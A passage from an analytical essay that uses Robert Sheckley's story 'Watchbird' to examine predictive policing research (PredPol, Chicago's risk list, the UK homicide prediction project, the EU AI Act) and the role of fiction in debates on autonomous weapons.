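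PredPol reasonably replied to the Oakland study that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for police. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered the objection that PredPol learns from crime reports and not arrests by saying that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

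*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) then examined arrests from a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler were founders of PredPol. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas, and a random draw decided whether the algorithm or a police analyst had chosen them. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the areas and days when an analyst did. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but arrests per reported crime were the same or lower.

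The trial is good evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts on this measure. It can't show that the analysts were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It also didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after years of use, which is the subject of the feedback research.

The founders defend prevention by arguing that police might be negligent if they had accurate forecasts of crime and ignored them for fear of bias. However, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Mohler et al. (2015) reported from the same trial that patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while those guided by analysts had no significant effect. Brantingham and colleagues later put the reduction from analysts' patrols at 3.5 per cent and conceded that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

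Newer work complicates the case against the software. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers where recent crime has been most concentrated. They ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any of it.

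Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the police shares of Black and white neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. On one measure, however, a hot spots method drifted fastest in most settings. In some cases the loop led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods. A city that drops predictive software and goes back to hot spots policing may therefore keep much of the problem.

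The watchbirds' loop differs from all of these because the watchbirds change what they count as a crime. In Oakland and Baltimore, the definition of a crime stays the same while police look harder in some places than in others, so the loop can be fixed by correcting for where they looked. That correction would not fix the watchbirds' loop. The result is also different, since PredPol's loop can send too many officers to one neighbourhood, but people would make any decision to use more force there.

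### Lists of likely offenders

In 2013 the Chicago police department drew up a list of 426 people whom a statistical model rated at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence, based on who had been arrested with whom. District commanders decided what to do about them. Lum and Isaac describe a visit in which a police commander warned Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, not to commit any further crimes.

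Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the study found no effect on the city's homicide trend. But they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers used the list to find suspects in open cases. If so, the list helped to create arrest records that would have made the same people look more dangerous the next time anyone ran the model. CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in a database of policing research, rates the evaluation as rigorous and records no evidence that the programme worked.

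Police may still be able to prevent violence by concentrating on a few people. Saunders and colleagues cite promising results from programmes that did so with people whom police and local residents had picked by hand. They also explain that a list alone is a weak basis for action, because someone at "very high risk" for homicide might still have a risk of only 1 per cent a year, and even an accurate prediction is useless unless police have an effective response to it. Chicago's police stopped using their list in 2019.

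The British government has since studied whether it can predict homicide. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, published in April 2025, disclosed a Homicide Prediction Project that had begun in January 2023. The Ministry of Justice was working with the Home Office and two police forces, and Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The ministry expected "health markers," such as those for mental health, addiction and self-harm, to have significant predictive power.

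The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to questions about the project, describes it as research that would not affect any individual's treatment and might lead to better protection of the public. The ministry says the study covered only people with at least one conviction before 2015, while Statewatch says the police data also covered victims, witnesses and missing people. The two statements may partly overlap, since a person with a conviction can also appear in police files as a victim. But Statewatch also found references to "future operationalisation" in the project's documents, which are hard to reconcile with a project meant only as research.

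The ministry expected the work to end on 31 December 2024. By April 2025, officials had renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to a Guardian article in Statewatch's *Media coverage*. It is not publicly known whether they have finished it, dropped it or used any of it. Scoring individuals is already routine elsewhere in British justice. Statewatch notes that judges and probation officers receive reoffending predictions from the OASys system, and that the ministry's own research found these predictions less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones.

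Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen either, because they don't score individuals. The word "solely" leaves it open to dispute whether the ban covers scores that combine a profile with other evidence. The ban doesn't bind Britain, where Liberty is still asking for compulsory independent testing of police AI.

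The EU rule would probably allow a machine that reacted to Dinelli's raised gun, because it would be responding to something he was doing. A machine that picked out Greco while he leaned against the wall would be harder to defend, and its legality might depend on whether it had detected the gun or only classified him as a certain type of man.

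## How far the story can inform policy

### Who cites "Watchbird"

Searches of research archives and the open web for the title and Sheckley's name found no scholarly paper, law article or official document on autonomous weapons or predictive policing that discusses "Watchbird". One may still exist, because the searches did not separately cover the archives of the United Nations, national parliaments or the US Congress.

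Most of the known mentions are brief. Boing Boing and The Late Enlightenment both posted about the story in February 2013, when American drone strikes were in the news, and the Boing Boing post is little more than a headline and a long quotation. Foster sets the story as "today's reading assignment" at the end of a column about Axon. Tangent Online briefly likens the watchbirds to Predator drones in a review of the radio play. The closest to an academic mention is a short review on a University of Sydney website, *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, which sums up the story in one word, "timely." Its author used another Sheckley book, *The Status Civilization* (1960), to help teach Hobbes's *Leviathan*.

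Scholars in these fields write about fiction other than "Watchbird". *The Literature of Drones* (2023), an article in a journal of science fiction studies, is about Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*. *From human to posthuman bias*, a paper from May 2026, lists twelve works that its authors think anticipated the present. It pairs Dick's "The Minority Report" with the PredPol software and includes a Ray Bradbury novel from the same year as "Watchbird", but nothing by Sheckley. Dick's vocabulary even appears in the titles of law journal articles, such as Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026). A story can be useful without being famous, but nobody can credit "Watchbird" with influencing policy.

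### *The Terminator*, Asimov and *Minority Report*

People arguing about autonomous weapons usually cite *The Terminator*. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on policy at the Pentagon, wonders in his book *Army of None* whether people would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. Mark Wolverton, who reviewed the book for the science magazine Undark, answers "Possibly not."

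There is little evidence either way. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter observes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely study it with observational data. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events. In a separate blog post, she reports that public support for a ban campaign doesn't change when pollsters replace "killer robots" with "fully autonomous weapons." She concludes that campaigners are channelling a fear people already have. But her comparison tests only the label. Respondents who heard "fully autonomous weapons" had grown up with the same films as those who heard "killer robots," so the result doesn't answer Scharre.

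A survey experiment described at Good Authority, a political science site, found that references to science fiction had no independent effect on opinion about autonomous weapons. People who had watched many frightening films about armed AI were more likely to oppose the weapons, but this is only an association, and the films may appeal to people who were already uneasy.

Academics treat Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics differently, as a rule that somebody might adopt. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In his 2020 essay *Breaking the First Law*, Colin Broadmoor attacks the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods for setting it aside. Murphy and Woods called the law an anachronism because armies already arm robots, and moot because robots can't infallibly recognise humans or perceive their intent. They proposed instead that people deploy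 a robot only if the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards.

Broadmoor emphasises that Murphy held a chair named after the arms manufacturer Raytheon and that Woods drew on work sponsored by the US Army. Those ties are a reason to read the two engineers carefully, but they don't refute them. His analogy with medicine is a better argument. Doctors have committed atrocities without making the Hippocratic oath irrelevant, so the existence of armed robots can't by itself make a rule against them irrelevant. He adds that if a machine can't tell who is human, that is a reason not to arm it. This is a good argument for a ban, but it doesn't show that the First Law would work as an instruction to a machine, which would have to recognise a human being and a harm before it could obey. *Machine Ethics*, a 2023 paper, examines this problem and argues that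 any attempt to program ethics into a robot would meet similar difficulties.

A scholar could make the same point with condition 2, the watchbirds' definition of murder. Unlike condition 2, the First Law also covers inaction. A watchbird that obeyed the First Law could not have killed Roger Greco, and it would have had to consider the surgeon's dying patient and the famine.

In predictive policing, officials and developers mostly mention fiction to deny a resemblance. R. Joshua Scannell's *This is Not Minority Report* recounts that participants at a 2009 US Justice Department symposium worried about how to get "that old Tom Cruise movie" out of the public's mind. *Predictive policing* (Perry, McInnis and colleagues, 2013), from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, uses "This Is Not Minority Report" in a section heading. Jeffrey Brantingham, who helped develop PredPol, said the same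 words to the *Guardian* in 2014.

These denials rest on different grounds. Brantingham said the film is about predicting who will commit a crime, whereas PredPol predicts where and when crime is likely. Perry and colleagues stressed that the software produces statistical estimates, not certainties. Both statements are true, but Brantingham's distinction does not apply to the Chicago police's list, which named people.

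Natasha Lennard, writing for VICE News, replied to Brantingham that police don't stop and frisk places. Wang (2017) develops the point in *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops* by asking what officers expect when they enter one of the red boxes that PredPol draws on a map. They may suspect anyone who walks through it, and American police can cite a crime hot spot as one ground for reasonable suspicion when they stop somebody. A forecast about a place can therefore change how police treat an individual. Wang also quotes PredPol's media strategist, Zach Friend, as saying of the software that "it kind of sounds like fiction, but it's more like science fact."

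Scannell thinks the film misleads people. It prompts them to ask whether police may arrest someone before a crime, and defenders of the software can truthfully reply that the Constitution forbids it, which leaves the unequal policing that already exists undiscussed. Scannell also argues that no algorithm could remove race from American policing, but his point about the film doesn't depend on that. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times, critics complained that the program led to heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods, and the constitutional reply doesn't address that complaint. A developer could dismiss a comparison with "Watchbird" just as easily, by pointing out that PredPol doesn't fly or give people electric shocks.

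### Why fiction enters the debate so easily

In the 2025 collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle argue that debates on these weapons take place in a "hybrid space" of fact and fiction. The term "autonomous weapons" can refer to drones, ships, robot soldiers or computer viruses, and its many definitions don't settle what a particular system can do. States also keep most of their work on these weapons secret. People fill the gaps from their imagination, drawing on films, geopolitical scenarios and ethical arguments, and what they imagine then affects investment, policy and weapon design.

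Armed forces also use fiction deliberately. In the kind of red teaming that Bareis and Bächle describe, people write creative accounts of possible futures to inform real decisions. War games have served a similar purpose since at least the nineteenth century. Although most drones are remote-controlled, they have made it easy to picture a machine that decides to kill by itself. Boing Boing readers, for example, had to point out that the drones of 2013 had human operators.

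The argument explains why someone might cite "Watchbird", but not how to tell a good comparison from a bad one. That requires looking at the weapons. Bareis and Bächle write that weapons completely beyond human control are largely a conceptual possibility. But they also quote the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Israel's Harpy drone already meets. The Harpy loiters over hostile territory and destroys any enemy radar it detects. A reader thinking of watchbirds could easily overlook it, because it targets radars and doesn't rewrite its own rules.

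### Is the story too silly to be a warning?

Some readers think "Watchbird" is too far-fetched to serve as a warning. One Boing Boing commenter objects that the drones have no off switches and that neither the testing nor the definition of murder passes "the laugh test." Jesse Willis of SFFaudio, however, doesn't mind the implausible technology.

The complaint about testing is partly unfair. The engineers have worked on the watchbird for at least six years. One manufacturer boasts of testing its resourcefulness, the police captain has read test results, and Gelsen's secretary calls the reports on the first week "wonderful." But these tests and reports seem to cover only how well the machines stop murders, not what else they might stop. The captain has also heard that engineers are only now fixing the machines to catch every murderer, so the results he read may come from watchbirds without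 learning circuits. Even a thorough test of the final model would have had limited value, because a watchbird changes once it is in service, and Gelsen complains that "no one is monitoring them."

Nothing in the plot excuses the remaining decision, to supply the whole country at once. A trial in one town with a slaughterhouse might have exposed the problem with only one worker knocked unconscious.

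The commenter also objects to the definition of murder, asking in disbelief whether it includes surgery. None of the engineers thought it did, and a human reading condition 2 would have made an exception for surgeons without noticing. That makes the mistake easier to understand, but it is still hard to believe that seven companies and a government approved the wording without one lawyer asking about hunters. The objection is valid here, since Sheckley is exaggerating for comic effect.

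The last complaint is wrong as stated, since engineers could turn the watchbirds off at the weekly check, but Sheckley never explains why nobody fitted a remote off switch. Another Boing Boing reader considers this a common fault of the genre, in which inventors since *Frankenstein* have built impossible machines without a kill switch.

The critic James Davis Nicoll has a reply to all three complaints. He wonders whether characters in stories about runaway machines have ever read one, then suggests that Sheckley's designers may well have done so and decided they were too smart for the warnings to apply. The text supports him. When Gelsen says the learning circuits worry him, Macintyre grins and guesses that his boss, like a lot of people, is afraid the machines will wake up and decide to rule the world. Macintyre knows the standard warning and is right that it doesn't apply, since the watchbirds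 never become conscious, but he takes this as proof that they are safe. Saying "This is not Minority Report" can have the same effect, when a developer rules out the danger in the film and the audience forgets to ask about any other.

The SFF Remembrance reviewer is not sure that the story supports a deeper reading than a general message about hubris and unforeseen consequences, and finds Sheckley's satire so ambiguous that it can come across as nihilism. The Sydney review draws a similarly general moral, that everyone obeys the law of unintended consequences. This is nearly useless as advice, because deciding not to build a machine has unintended consequences too. But readers can learn from condition 2 without knowing what Sheckley believed, by looking for the cases its drafters forgot, as a lawyer would with a draft statute.

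### Forecast, illustration and proof

Much of the disagreement about "Watchbird" comes from people using it for different purposes. The Boing Boing headline presents the story as a forecast. It is a poor forecast of technology, because no police force has a sensor that can detect a coming murder. Sheckley's idea of machines that pool what they learn was more accurate, but picking out the successes afterwards is a weak test of foresight. The twelve works in *From human to posthuman bias* have the same problem, since a list of correct predictions that omits the failed ones can't show how often science fiction is right.

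The story is much better as an illustration of how a rule can fail. *Authoritarian Recursions* (2025) likewise recommends reading Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films, as one of several "cautionary heuristics" and not as prophecy. The paper discusses military systems that create a closed loop by defining threats from their own earlier engagements. "Watchbird" would have been the better example, because Sheckley follows such a loop stage by stage, while the films spend little time on how Skynet reaches its conclusions.

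*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) suggests a practical way to use such material. It turns scenes from science fiction into questions about what a robot should do, and compares people's choices with those of Google's Gemini model under a written "robot constitution." In one scene, the waste-compacting robot WALL-E finds a green sprout in a boot and must choose whether to tend it, ignore it or destroy it. Sheckley's operating theatre scene could easily become a question about whether a machine should strike someone it sees lowering a knife towards an unconscious body. If a proposed rule gives the wrong answer, its drafters can correct it before anyone builds the machine. However, the method catches only failures that somebody has thought of, and engineers who remembered the surgeon might still have forgotten the driver switching off his ignition.

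"Watchbird" cannot prove that a policy is wrong, because Sheckley chose the outcome. Gelsen tells the manufacturers that "you can't cure human problems by mechanization," and the disaster around him seems to support him. But Macintyre had earlier offered to design a restricting circuit for the watchbirds, and nobody tries one. If Sheckley had let it work, the same premise would have produced a story in favour of the machines. Supporters of such machines can't rely on the plot either, since the early fall in violent crime is as invented as the famine. Anyone deciding whether to fund or ban a real system needs to know how often it makes mistakes and what happens to the people it flags, and that information has to come from field trials and records.
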